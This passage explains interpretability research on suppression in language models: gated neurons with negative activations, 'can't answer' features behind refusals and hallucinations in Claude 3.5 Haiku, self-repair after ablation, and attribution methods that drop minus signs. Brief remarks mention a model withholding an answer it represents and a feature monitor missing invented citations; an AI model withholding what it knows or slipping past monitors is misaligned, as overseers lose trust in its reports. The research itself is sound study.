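Here x is the normalized stream, g and v are the neuron's two input vectors, and w is its output vector. The first dot product is the gate value, and the gate multiplies the second. Swish(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z)) is close to z when z is large and positive, and close to zero when z is large and negative. In between, it dips below zero, to about −0.28.

Suppose that w has a dot product of +0.5 with the unembedding vector of "war". One neuron can then do four things, depending on the signs of its two values:

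| Gate value | Gate after Swish | Second value | Activation | Effect on "war" logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | +1.76 | +3 | +5.28 | +2.64 |
| +2 | +1.76 | −3 | −5.28 | −2.64 |
| −1 | −0.27 | +3 | −0.81 | −0.40 |
| −1 | −0.27 | −3 | +0.81 | +0.40 |

When the gate is open (its value is positive), the neuron either adds w to the stream or subtracts it. Someone looking only at w would conclude that the neuron promotes "war", which is wrong in two of the four rows.

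A negative activation does not by itself mean suppression, either, because the neuron's contribution is the product of its activation and w. Gerstner and Schütze point out that reversing the signs of both v and w leaves the neuron's behavior unchanged. In the first row, the activation would become −5.28 and the dot product of w with "war" would become −0.5, but the effect on the logit would still be +2.64.

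Gerstner and Schütze used the angle between v and w to sort neurons by what they do to a signal they detect. A neuron strengthens the signal if the two vectors point the same way (enrichment) and weakens it if they point in opposite directions (depletion). For example, when the stream represents "review" as the likely next word, a depletion neuron that detects this signal writes "minus review". They examined 12 models with up to 9 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Yi families. In all of them, the typical neuron tended toward enrichment in the early and middle layers and toward depletion near the end.

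This fits the late shift toward suppression neurons in GPT-2 and Pythia, and the hints that Elhage and colleagues saw of components that clear space in the residual stream. However, Gerstner and Schütze classified the neurons from their weights alone, which doesn't show how often each one strengthens or weakens a signal on real text. A depletion neuron can reverse its role when its gate value is slightly negative.

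### Negative activations in current models

In *GLUScope*, Gerstner and Schütze (2026) ran the open model OLMo-7B on about 20 million tokens to see how often each combination of signs occurs for a neuron's gate value and second value. Neuron 31.9634, in the last layer, has an output vector that closely matches "again" and two reading vectors that both correspond to "minus again". Because the two reading vectors are so similar, the gate value and the second value should usually have the same sign, so the activation should usually be positive.

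In 67.7% of the neuron's activations, the gate value was positive and the second value was negative. Their product is negative, so the neuron was subtracting the "again" vector. The strongest examples came before adverbs such as "meanwhile", "instead" and "later". In another 17.34%, both values were negative, which made the activation positive. These examples were easy to interpret because "again" was often the correct next word or at least a plausible one, as after "once". Here the neuron strengthened a prediction that the stream already contained.

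A tool that collected only the neuron's largest positive activations would have missed this. Those activations occurred when the gate value and the second value were both positive, and Gerstner and Schütze found no obvious pattern in them. *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax* makes the broader point that many studies of neurons have focused on large positive values, a habit left over from the older design. It found that values below zero play an active role in a small group of neurons that distinguish between similar inputs.

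Studies from November 2026 treat both positive and negative activations as meaningful from the start. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from the Anthropic Fellows Program, describes neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B. The neuron promotes "John" in a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in one about the author of the fourth Gospel. Its gate is open only when its activation is negative, so it adds −w, which promotes "John". An automatically generated description of the text that activates the neuron doesn't mention John.

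*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a companion post, describes a neuron as a "context-gated steering vector" and uses neurons to study, among other things, models trained to forget hazardous facts. In a gated neuron, the context determines how far and in which direction the neuron moves the residual stream along its output vector.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) at the interpretability company Goodfire found that neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B have most of their influence at both extremes of their range, above the 97th percentile and below the 3rd (*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*). In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a Goodfire essay, Cammarata counts the positive and negative sides of each neuron as separate "poles". Cammarata estimated from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B that about 90% of poles have one main job. A researcher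 who examined only positive activations would miss half of the poles.

Researchers disagree about how many neurons one has to check. Tigges and colleagues studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which passes each token through only some of its MLP blocks, called experts. When they zeroed the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) allowed the same rise in 23 open models and found that larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number rose from about 14,000 neurons per token to about 286,000.

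A search for suppression in a large model may therefore have to cover hundreds of thousands of signed contributions at each token. The average prediction error is a poor guide to which of them can be ignored. A neuron that suppresses one rare answer hardly affects the average, and activations behind a closed gate, like those that strengthen "again" in OLMo, tend to be weak because the Swish function limits them.

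### "Can't answer" features that are on by default

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) give the clearest case of release from inhibition in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They used the tracing method of Ameisen and colleagues to study, among other things, how Claude 3.5 Haiku avoids making up facts about people it knows nothing about.

A language model first learns to continue text, and "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" would normally be followed by a sport. Without chat formatting, Claude 3.5 Haiku completed this sentence with "Pickleball". When a user asked in a chat which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model apologized and replied that it could find no record of such a sports figure. Later training to respond as an assistant had added something that prevented the guess.

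Lindsey and colleagues traced the first word of the apology. Features related to sports promoted the name of a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features promoted the apology more strongly. These "can't answer" features are active when the assistant states that it lacks information or corrects a user's premise. They receive positive input from features that are generally active in chat-format prompts, so the format alone tends to turn them on. Features for unfamiliar names add to this input.

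Something must therefore turn the "can't answer" features off when the model knows the answer. When Lindsey and colleagues asked the same question about Michael Jordan, the model answered "Basketball", and all the "can't answer" features were inactive or weaker than before. Attribution graphs normally leave out inactive features, so the researchers traced the inputs to these features specifically. They found that features related to Michael Jordan activated features for known entities and known answers, which in turn sent negative input to the "can't answer" features.

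When the model recognizes a name, its known-entity features activate and inhibit the "can't answer" features. The apology then no longer competes strongly with the sports features. With Michael Batkin, the known-entity features stay inactive, so they don't inhibit the "can't answer" features.

### Steering the circuit

An account like this predicts what should happen when researchers change one group of features and leave the rest of the prompt alone. Lindsey and colleagues tested several such predictions in Claude 3.5 Haiku itself:

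| Prompt | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin | Activate the known-entity and known-answer features | The model names a seemingly random sport, in one case chess |
| Michael Jordan | Inhibit the known-answer features | The model sometimes replies with a word such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" |
| Michael Jordan | Activate the unfamiliar-name features | Not enough to make the model decline to answer |

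The first two results support the account. The intervention in the Batkin test gave the model no information about Batkin, so it could only remove the obstacle to guessing. The test that inhibited the known-answer features did not target the features for Michael Jordan, which lie earlier in the chain. The model may still have represented "basketball" while giving a different reply, which would count as withholding.

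The third result fits less well. If unfamiliar-name features help turn on the "can't answer" features, we might expect strongly activating them to produce an apology. Perhaps the inhibition from the Jordan features is too strong to overcome this way, or the connection matters less than the graph suggests. The interventions also had to be large compared with the features' normal activations to have interesting effects. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have identified only part of the mechanism.

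### Hallucination as misplaced inhibition

The same circuit may explain some false answers. When a user asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude 3.5 Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. When the user asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher who helped carry out the study, the model replied that it could not confidently name one.

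In the Batson case, the "can't answer" features were active and none of the known-answer features were. Activating the known-answer features made the model invent a paper, and stronger activation had a stronger effect. In the Karpathy case, several of the known-entity and known-answer features from the Jordan prompt were active, though only weakly compared with that prompt. They inhibited both the "can't answer" and the unfamiliar-name features, probably because the model recognized Karpathy's name, although it could not reliably recall a paper of his.

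Invented numbers show why weak activation can be enough. Each column adds up the inputs to one "can't answer" feature, which activates if the sum is above zero:

| Input from | Batkin | Jordan | Karpathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat format | +4 | +4 | +4 |
| Unfamiliar-name features | +3 | 0 | 0 |
| Known-entity and known-answer features | 0 | −10 | −5 |
| Sum | +7 | −6 | −1 |
| Activation | 7 | 0 | 0 |

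The inhibition for Karpathy is half as strong as for Jordan, but it still keeps the feature at zero. If a researcher halved it again, to −2.5, the sum would be +1.5 and the feature would activate. Lindsey and colleagues made a corresponding change when they substantially inhibited the known-entity and known-answer features. The "can't answer" and unfamiliar-name features became more active, and the model eventually declined to answer. This directly demonstrates release from inhibition, because the researchers changed only the features that were suppressing the others.

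In this account, the inhibition responds to how familiar the name is, which is a rough guide to whether the model knows a particular fact about the person. A monitor that flagged strong activity in the "can't answer" features would therefore flag the apology about Batkin, but it might well miss the invented citation, just as it would not flag the correct answer about Jordan.

### How far the evidence goes

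These findings come from a few prompts that the researchers chose because they gave informative results. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs provide satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they call the published cases a biased sample. The Karpathy example shows that misplaced inhibition can produce a false answer, but it doesn't show what share of false answers arise this way. A model could also hallucinate because it has stored a wrong fact, in which case inhibiting the "can't answer" features would be consistent with what the model represents.

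The tracing method adds its own uncertainty. The graphs describe the version with sparse features, which only approximates Claude 3.5 Haiku, and they hold the original model's attention patterns fixed. They can show that a feature for a known name inhibits another feature, but not why an attention head moved information about the name to the position where this happens. Steering the original model is an independent check only past the layer where the intervention ends, because up to that layer the procedure forces features to respond as the graph predicts. Lindsey and colleagues therefore rely most on changes in the model's replies.

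Earlier experiments with sparse autoencoders on a second model, Google's small open model Gemma 2 2B, found directions that represent whether the model recognizes an entity. Steering along them made the chat version hallucinate about unknown entities or refuse questions about known ones. The directions for unknown entities also reduced the attention of heads that extract facts about the entity. Inhibition may therefore interfere with recalling a fact as well as stating it.

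Those experiments used only English prompts. A later post, *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, also examined the same model in Arabic, using sparse features that imitate the MLP layers. It found shared entity features spread over layers 4 to 10, whereas the earlier work found the strongest signal at layer 9. Steering also worked in Arabic, even where the model's knowledge was wrong. When asked about the Eiffel Tower in Arabic, the model confidently predicted "Dubai" instead of "Paris". This suggests that the features track whether the model treats something as known, even when its answer is wrong.

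The Gemma results support the link between recognizing a name and agreeing to answer. They are weaker evidence that other models refuse by default and that known names turn this refusal off. Arora and colleagues repeated one of Lindsey and colleagues' case studies in Llama 3.1 8B, using neurons in place of sparse features. In that case study, the model works out the capital of the state that contains a given city, and they found small sets of neurons for the intermediate steps. This makes the general approach more credible, but they did not test the "can't answer" circuit. No study discussed here has traced that circuit in a newer frontier model.

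## Self-repair after a component is removed

Lindsey and colleagues activated the "can't answer" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku by inhibiting the features that keep them at zero. An ablation can also activate suppressed components unintentionally. When a researcher removes a head that promotes a word, a later head that suppresses the word may do so less strongly, and other heads may begin to promote it. The output then changes by less than the removed head's direct effect.

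### The gap between a direct effect and an ablation

In the "All's fair in love and" example, copying heads add 5 to the logit of "love", a suppression head subtracts 3, and everything else adds 1. If the copying heads disappeared and nothing else changed, the logit would fall from +3 to −2. But the suppression head responds to the prediction that the copying heads create. Without that prediction it has little left to suppress, so its contribution might shrink to −0.5:

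| Contribution to "love" | Ordinary run | Copying heads removed, no response | Copying heads removed, suppression head responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying heads | +5 | 0 | 0 |
| Suppression head | −3 | −3 | −0.5 |
| Everything else | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Logit of "love" | +3 | −2 | +0.5 |

The logit falls by 2.5 instead of 5. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the gap between the two changes:

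self-repair = change in logit − change in the component's direct effect

Here it is −2.5 − (−5) = 2.5, so later changes make up for half of the loss.

Self-repair can also be negative. Suppose a researcher zeroes the suppression head instead, and another suppression head responds by subtracting 1. "Love" rises from +3 to +5 rather than +6, and self-repair is 2 − 3 = −1. If the removed component had promoted the word, a negative value would mean that later components relied on its output and perform worse without it. Rushing and Nanda call this downstream breakage and don't count it as repair.

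Suppression heads in GPT-2 Small compensate for each other. When L10H7 lowers a word's logit, the word becomes a weaker prediction and L11H10 suppresses it less. Ablating L10H7 therefore tends to make L11H10 suppress more. McDougall and colleagues traced up to half of L10H7's indirect effect on prediction error to this connection. Ablating one suppression head may thus do little to bring back a missing word, even if the head had been suppressing that word.

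### From backup heads to whole layers

Wang and colleagues discovered self-repair while studying how GPT-2 Small completes the sentence about Mary and John. They ablated the name movers, the heads that copy "Mary" to the output, by replacing their outputs with averages from sentences with three unrelated names. Other heads, which normally do little of this copying, then took over, and the researchers named them backup name movers.

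Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) later measured how well this works in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. On their prompts, ablating all three name movers lowered the average logit difference between the right and wrong names only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the combined direct effect of eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When the researchers also held the backup heads' outputs at their ordinary values, the difference fell by a further 0.57. The backup heads' response was therefore one reason the initial drop was small.

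In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found self-repair in a much larger model, with 7 billion parameters, from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport an athlete played. For each prompt, they replaced the output of one layer at a time with that layer's output on other prompts (resample ablation) and measured the logit of the model's preferred token.

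McGrath and colleagues found that, for most prompts and layers, ablating a layer did less damage than its direct effect predicted. It should do at least that much, because ablation also takes information away from later layers. In the examples they show, ablating one attention layer made a later one contribute more, while the remaining attention layers hardly changed. They named this compensation the Hydra effect.

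Late MLP layers also compensated for the removal of an attention layer that promoted the preferred token. They often lowered that token's logit in the ordinary run, and they lowered it less after the removal. Together, the two responses restored about 70% of the loss at middle layers. Compensation by later layers tracked the removed layer's direct effect most closely at layer 23 of 32, where the size of that effect accounted for 92% of the variation in compensation. Almost all of the compensation at that depth came from weaker suppression by MLP layers.

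Both studies used narrow sets of prompts. Rushing and Nanda instead used ordinary text from The Pile, the Pythia models' training dataset. They ran Pythia-1B on a million tokens, resample-ablated each head in turn, and compared the change in the correct token's logit with the head's direct effect. They repeated the measurements in other models, including GPT-2 and Llama-7B, and looked in particular at the 2% of tokens on which each head had its largest direct effect.

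Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but on average it was incomplete, so ablation still left a noticeable loss. The amount of repair varied widely between tokens. On some there was almost none, while on others it exceeded the head's original contribution and the model did better without the head. For head L20H14 in Pythia-410M, the direct effect on a token had no clear relationship to the change after ablation. A rule such as "late heads recover 70% of their direct effect" would therefore be wrong for most individual predictions.

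### Suppression that falls away

McDougall and colleagues measured how much of the repair in the Mary and John task comes from copy suppression, in which a head lowers the logit of an earlier word that the model is about to repeat. They ablated the name movers and recorded how much each later head's contribution to the logit difference changed. A head's share of the repair is its change divided by the sum of all the changes. The two negative heads, L10H7 and L11H10, together accounted for 39% of the repair.

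Backup heads account for much of the rest, and they respond to the name movers in the opposite way:

| | Negative heads | Backup heads |
|---|---|---|
| When name movers copy "Mary" | Attend to "Mary" more | Attend to "Mary" less |
| Effect of attending to "Mary" | Lower its logit | Raise its logit |
| After name movers are gone | Suppress "Mary" less | Copy "Mary" more |

The name movers' output normally inhibits the backup heads by turning their attention away from "Mary". Ablating the name movers removes this inhibition, so the backup heads respond. When McDougall and colleagues removed only the part of the name movers' output that lay along the unembedding vector of "Mary", most backup heads barely responded, so the inhibiting signal doesn't seem to be the prediction of "Mary" itself. Some part of the output orthogonal to that vector must matter, but the researchers don't know what it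 represents.

Rushing and Nanda traced the weaker suppression in MLP layers to individual "erasure neurons", which partly cancel what an earlier component wrote. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and an erasure neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Ablating the head removes both contributions, so the logit falls by only 0.3. They call this loss of suppression "anti-erasure".

Researchers ablated attention head L10H11 in Pythia-160M and examined the tokens on which the last MLP layer compensated most. On many of them, the neuron that contributed most to the repair had a negative direct effect on the correct token in the ordinary run and a less negative one after the ablation. The layer as a whole usually supported the correct token strongly, so its output did not reveal that one of its neurons was suppressing that token.

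A few neurons often accounted for much of the self-repair. In the Llama-7B layer that Rushing and Nanda studied, which has 11,008 neurons, the most important neuron restored at least 10% of a head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. But the neurons involved changed with the text. When head L10H11 was removed, no neuron ranked among the ten most important on more than 16% of tokens. Rushing and Nanda suggest a link to suppression neurons, each of which makes a particular set of related tokens less likely. They also estimate that about 40% of the neurons in such a layer make small changes that largely cancel out, so anti-erasure explains only part of what the layer does.

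### Repair by rescaling

Some self-repair comes from the final layer normalization and needs no response from any head or neuron. Components that support the same token tend to write in similar directions, so removing one usually shortens the residual stream. This shrinks the normalization's divisor, which scales up the contributions of the remaining components. Entropy neurons do the opposite, lowering the model's confidence by lengthening the stream and so increasing the divisor.

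Let S be the divisor in the ordinary run and S′ the divisor after the ablation. If nothing else responds, Rushing and Nanda show that

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the correct token has a logit of 10, a head contributes 1 of it, and removing the head makes S/S′ equal to 1.05. The first term is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 and the second is 1.05 × (−1) = −1.05. The logit falls by 0.55 instead of 1, so rescaling has offset 0.45 of the loss.

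The effect on the model's choice is smaller, because rescaling also enlarges the logits of rival tokens. If the closest rival has a logit of 5 and the head doesn't affect it directly, rescaling raises that logit to 5.25. The correct token's lead then shrinks from 5 to 4.2, compared with 4 without rescaling, so rescaling restores only 0.2 of the lead.

Attention and MLP run in parallel in Pythia-160M, so no head or neuron can respond to the loss of a head in the last layer. This isolates the effect of the final LayerNorm. Rushing and Nanda ablated the last-layer head L11H2 and examined the tokens it supported most. The LayerNorm's divisor shrank in 90.66% of cases under resample ablation, 98.75% when they replaced the head's output with its average, and 100% when they replaced it with zero. Zeroing another head in that layer sometimes raised the logit of a token that head had been supporting.

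Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization may account for around 30% of self-repair, but they warn against treating this as a precise figure. They measured repair by normalization as a share of each head's direct effect, using only the 2% of tokens on which that head had the largest effect. They limited the share on each token to between 0 and 100%, so tokens on which normalization repaired more than the head's entire direct effect were counted as 100%.

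Other interventions give a lower figure. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) studied four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and attributed at most 4.5% of the responses they checked to rescaling. They replaced a neuron's activation on a true statement with its value on a matching false one, or the reverse. This swap does not necessarily shorten the residual stream, so the size of the rescaling effect depends partly on the ablation method.

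Attention weights can also compensate automatically, because they must add up to 1. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a head puts a weight of 0.5 on each of two words that carry the same information. Removing the attention score for one word moves all the weight to the other, so the head's output stays the same. The output changes only if both scores are removed.

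### Repair in larger models

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, separated these sources of repair exactly. They used the Mary and John task and ablated retrieval heads, which attend to the right name and support it. The fall in the logit difference then satisfies

fall = direct contribution removed − suppression released − backup response − normalization effect

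Ablating the ten retrieval heads with the largest direct effects in GPT-2 XL caused changes later in the model that restored 0.97 logits. Weaker copy suppression supplied 0.32 of this, and other heads and MLP layers supplied 0.51, which leaves about 0.14 for normalization.

They then compared six Pythia models trained on the same data. They set the damage to about 0.8 logits in each model and, in separate runs, held selected heads at their ordinary outputs so that those heads could not respond. The table gives the fall in the logit difference as a share of the direct contribution removed:

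| Pythia model | All heads free to respond | Backup heads held fixed | Backup and suppression heads held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | −8% | 10% | 91% |
| 1B | −28% | −16% | 103% |
| 1.4B | −4% | 50% | 66% |
| 2.8B | 54% | 148% | 199% |
| 6.9B | 68% | 81% | 109% |
| 12B | 68% | 103% | 120% |

A negative share means that the right name's lead grew, and a share above 100% means that it shrank by more than the removed heads had contributed directly. The lead therefore grew slightly in the three smaller models after the removal. With both groups of heads held fixed, the 410-million-parameter model lost almost all of the removed contribution. The three larger models lost 54 to 68% of the removed contribution even when their heads could respond normally. Holding the heads fixed increased the damage, so their responses still compensated for some of the loss, but they restored less of the lead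 than in the smaller models.

One reason is that the larger models had less suppression to release. In ordinary runs, copy suppression lowered the correct name's lead by about 1.1 logits in the 410-million-parameter model and by 0.2 in the 12-billion-parameter one. But Gupta and colleagues counted only two suppression heads in each model. If larger models spread suppression over more heads, as the weak copy suppression in Llama-2 might suggest, they would have counted the additional suppression as part of the backup response. The backup response was spread over more heads in larger models. At 1 billion parameters, one head supplied at least 90% of the positive response by attention heads, while at 12 billion it took 34 heads.

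Compression can cause similar damage. Gupta and colleagues rounded the retrieval heads' weights to 4 bits, a common way to make models cheaper to run. This reduced the heads' contribution, and the share of that reduction that reached the output rose overall from 55% in the smallest Pythia model to 91% in the largest. An engineer who tested compression only on the small model could therefore underestimate its effect on the large one.

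It isn't clear that repair generally weakens with model size. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) ablated the five strongest induction heads, which continue repeated text, in several models. This destroyed between 3.6% and 63.7% of the gain from induction, with the smallest losses in GPT-2 Medium and GPT-2 Large. Larger models may have more induction heads, so that five are a smaller share of the total. The result conflicts with an informal observation by Rushing and Nanda that induction heads don't seem to benefit from self-repair.

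### Did models learn to repair themselves?

Models don't lose attention heads in ordinary use, so it is puzzling that they can compensate when one is removed. Wang and colleagues suspected that this ability comes from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network and so encourages it to develop backups. But McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without dropout. They proposed instead that training updates might occasionally break components, which would make backups useful during training even if they have no use afterward. They describe this "natural dropout" as conjecture, and no study discussed here has tested it.

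Alternatively, repair may be a by-product of what components do in every run. Rescaling fits this explanation because it follows from the arithmetic of normalization. Released suppression fits too, because the suppression head in the running example does not have to detect the ablation. It responds to the prediction of "love", which the ablation weakens.

Ahmad and colleagues tested the by-product reading by changing a signal gradually instead of deleting it. They asked four models whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers moved these neurons' activations in steps from their values on one statement to their values on the matching statement with the opposite answer. At each step, they measured the contribution of later units to the verdict.

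A backup that switches on after a failure should stay inactive until the signal falls below some level, then respond sharply. A component that always opposes the signal should respond in proportion. In the running example, a suppression head that contributes −3 at full signal and −0.5 with no signal would contribute −1.75 at half strength. Ahmad and colleagues write this relationship as

contribution = baseline + slope × signal strength

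For the suppression head, the baseline was −0.5 and the slope was −2.5. Of 81 later units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. The slope was negative for 52 of those 68, so their contributions rose as the signal weakened. Lines fitted to each unit's contributions at three signal strengths predicted its contributions at two others, with a median error of 9% of the unit's response range.

This is good evidence against a sudden switch in the units Ahmad and colleagues tested, which they chose because the units' output vectors were related to words for truth or falsity. This evidence covers a single task, and a straight line does not explain why training produced the opposition. They also applied their method to the Mary and John task in GPT-2 Small, where seven of the ten heads they could test followed the same pattern, all with negative slopes. This agrees with the finding that name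 movers inhibit backup heads in ordinary runs.

Later layers also cancel earlier ones without any ablation. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) used cosine similarity to compare the directions in which layers write. Cosine similarity is 1 for the same direction, 0 for right angles and −1 for opposite directions. In five of seven model families, the similarity between adjacent layers averaged about −0.2, while layers further apart showed no such opposition. Changing the strength of one layer's output changed the next layer's correction roughly in proportion.

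The pattern was absent early in the training of OLMo 7B, appeared about a fifth of the way through, and then strengthened. Models therefore learn to make these corrections, and some self-repair could be a side effect. The corrections cannot explain all self-repair, because GPT-2 models also self-repair but don't show this pattern between layers.

Rushing and Nanda offer another explanation, which they call the iterative inference hypothesis. On this view, each layer refines the provisional answer in the residual stream. Several heads can copy a name, and the output of the first to do so keeps later heads from copying it again. If that first head is removed, a later head copies the name instead.

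Some evidence supports this. Backup name movers do copy names in other kinds of text, and they begin copying in the Mary and John task when they receive the stream that the name movers normally read. L21H1, a head in GPT-2 Medium, contributes less when a researcher adds its own output to its input, as if the work were already done. But many circuits require components in different layers to do different jobs, and another head cannot easily take over such a job.

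The evidence favors the view that self-repair is a by-product of other learned mechanisms rather than a function that training selected to cope with damage. Models learn suppression, corrections and spare copying ability, all of which can affect ordinary runs. These mechanisms also produce the response to an ablation, without a separate repair system. Gupta and colleagues found that copy suppression broadly grew during training along with a tendency of middle layers to favor the right name too strongly. This is consistent with copy suppression being a learned correction, but they only observed the two developing together.

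### What a small ablation effect can hide

If removing a component hardly changes the model's output, the component may have been idle. Or it may have been important, but other components took over its role after it was removed. It may also have been strongly active but had no net effect on the answer because later components were already canceling its output.

The ablation result alone cannot distinguish these cases. A researcher also has to measure the component's direct effect in the ordinary run and check which later contributions change when it is removed. Rushing and Nanda note that even then, it is unclear what the "true effect" of a fully compensated component would be. The direct effect measures what the component contributes in the ordinary run, while the ablation result measures how well the model performs without it.

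An ablated run can also differ from the ordinary run by more than the missing part because, as Ahmad and colleagues point out, replacing an activation with zero may send a signal of its own. Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 for true statements and 4 for false ones, with a neutral value of 5. Setting the activation to 0 moves it five times as far from neutral as a false statement does, instead of removing the neuron's information about truth. Replacing it with an average near 5 comes closer to removing that information, although the right neutral value can differ between pairs of statements.

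Rushing and Nanda recommend holding the normalization divisor fixed, changing only one route through the network (as path patching does), or avoiding zero ablation. They also caution against exaggerating the problem. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, so partial repair will rarely hide the most important ones. Repair is more likely to cause errors about moderately important components, or on narrow sets of prompts where it is nearly complete.

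Fast attribution methods need their own corrections. They often estimate the effect of an ablation from a gradient, which measures how the output responds to a tiny change in a component. When two words carry the same information to a head, the gradient for either attention score is close to zero, because any attention one word loses goes to the other. Edin and colleagues compare this to a firing squad of two. Stopping one soldier from shooting would not save the prisoner, but it would be wrong to conclude that neither was responsible.

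Their method, Gradient Interaction Modifications, flattens the attention weights when it calculates the gradient, which approximates removing several scores at once. It also treats the normalization divisor as fixed. It achieved the best results on a benchmark for locating circuits. *AtP* (2024) instead repeats the gradient calculation with individual layers blocked, so that direct and indirect effects are less likely to cancel. In its experiments, this either reduced the number of important components the method missed or left it unchanged.

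Neither correction is designed to find a backup that is completely inactive in the ordinary run. Gong and colleagues prove that such a backup can have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect as an irrelevant component. Their method, conditional co-ablation, therefore measures each candidate twice, once in the intact model and once after removing a chosen set of components:

score = size of ablation effect after removal − size of ablation effect before removal

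Suppose ablating a head changes the output by 0.1 in the intact model and by 0.9 after the name movers are removed. Its score is the difference, 0.8, which suggests that it is a backup. An irrelevant head might change the output by 0.1 in both cases and score 0.

In GPT-2 Small, this score ranked a known backup head above another randomly chosen head 94.1% of the time. The best method that used only the intact model, the corrected gradients from *AtP*, did so 66.5% of the time. When Gong and colleagues removed other sets of heads that caused similar damage, the score's figure fell to about 40%, so it was not just responding to any disruption. Holding the divisor fixed raised the original figure from 94.1% to 98.3%.

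Results are weaker outside this well-studied circuit. In 11 of 12 further tests, heads with higher scores tended to do more of the repair, but the average correlation was only 0.12. In eight models from outside the GPT-2 family, the method found heads that explained repair better than randomly chosen heads did. The method also requires the researcher to know which components to remove. If the source of a suppressed answer is unknown, the researcher would have to search for the right combination of components as well as the right test.

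## Negative attributions and explanations by absent concepts

Ablating a large model's components one at a time takes a separate run for each. Attribution methods need much less compute because they can score every component, or every part of the input, in one or a few passes. A negative score means that the component or part of the input lowered the output, so negative scores can reveal suppression. But common ways of calculating and displaying attributions lose many of the minus signs. A concept that affects the output by being absent also gets no score, because it isn't in the input.

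### What a negative attribution means

One simple method, gradient × input, multiplies each input by the gradient of the output with respect to that input. Suppose the output is 4 times the first input minus 3 times the second, and both inputs are 2. The attributions are +8 and −6, which add up to the output, 2. The same calculation works for heads, neurons and features, with activations in place of inputs.

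The sign of an attribution depends on which output the researcher chooses. In the "All's fair in love and" example, the suppression head has an attribution of −3 for the logit of "love", but +3 for the logit of "war" minus the logit of "love". A negative attribution therefore doesn't mean that a component makes the answer worse.

An attribution's sign also depends on the value the input is compared with. Gradient × input implicitly compares each input with zero. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) introduces DeepLIFT, which lets the researcher choose a reference input instead. DeepLIFT divides among the inputs the difference between the actual output and the output on the reference. An input of 2 with a weight of −3 has an attribution of −6 relative to a reference of 0, but +3 relative to a reference of 3.

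*Differential Backpack Language Models* (2026) describes a language model designed to make such scores easy to read. A Backpack model stores several "sense" vectors for each word and predicts the next word from a weighted sum of them. This version allows negative weights, which a Backpack model normally does not. After training, 45% of the total weight was negative, and the model could not function without the negative weights. Every sense had positive weights in some contexts and negative ones in others, so there was no separate group of inhibitory senses. In the linear versions, each attribution matched the effect of removing that contribution. Once the model included an MLP, the median attribution was off by 43 to 48%.

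### Three ways to lose a minus sign

Some methods rank components by the size of their attributions and ignore the sign, so a head that subtracts 3 from a logit ranks the same as one that adds 3. Two older methods for image networks, deconvolutional networks and guided backpropagation, pass an importance signal backward through the network and set it to zero wherever it becomes negative. Shrikumar and colleagues point out that these methods can fail to highlight inputs that lower the output.

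Positive and negative attributions can also cancel. If two neurons in a layer contribute +4 and −4 to a logit, together they add nothing to the layer's total. Similarly, a head that adds 2 to the logit on half of the prompts and subtracts 2 on the other half has an average contribution of zero. Keeping separate totals for positive and negative contributions avoids both problems.

The third way is harder to fix because the method never produces a minus sign. Take a unit that outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise, a function known as ReLU. It receives +2 from a source and −5 from an inhibitor. The sum is −3, so the output is 0. A tiny change to either input leaves the sum below zero and the output at 0, so the gradient is 0 as well. Yet removing the inhibitor would raise the output to 2. Four methods give these attributions:

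| Method | Source (+2) | Inhibitor (−5) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, starting from zero | 0 | 0 |
| Removing one input at a time | 0 | −2 |
| Averaging over the order of adding inputs | +1 | −1 |

Integrated gradients accumulates gradients while scaling all inputs from a starting value to their actual values. It often helps when the gradient is zero only at the end of that path. Here the sum goes straight from 0 down to −3, so the gradient is zero along the whole path.

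The last row starts with both inputs switched off. If the source is switched on first, it raises the output to 2, and the inhibitor then lowers it to 0. If the inhibitor is switched on first, neither input changes the output. Averaged over the two orders, the source's effect is +1 and the inhibitor's is −1. These averages are called Shapley values. DeepLIFT's RevealCancel rule approximates them by treating positive and negative contributions separately.

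Choosing a different reference also helps. If the reference has the source on and the inhibitor off, the reference output is 2, and DeepLIFT assigns the whole difference of −2 to the inhibitor. But the researcher must already suspect the inhibitor to choose that reference.

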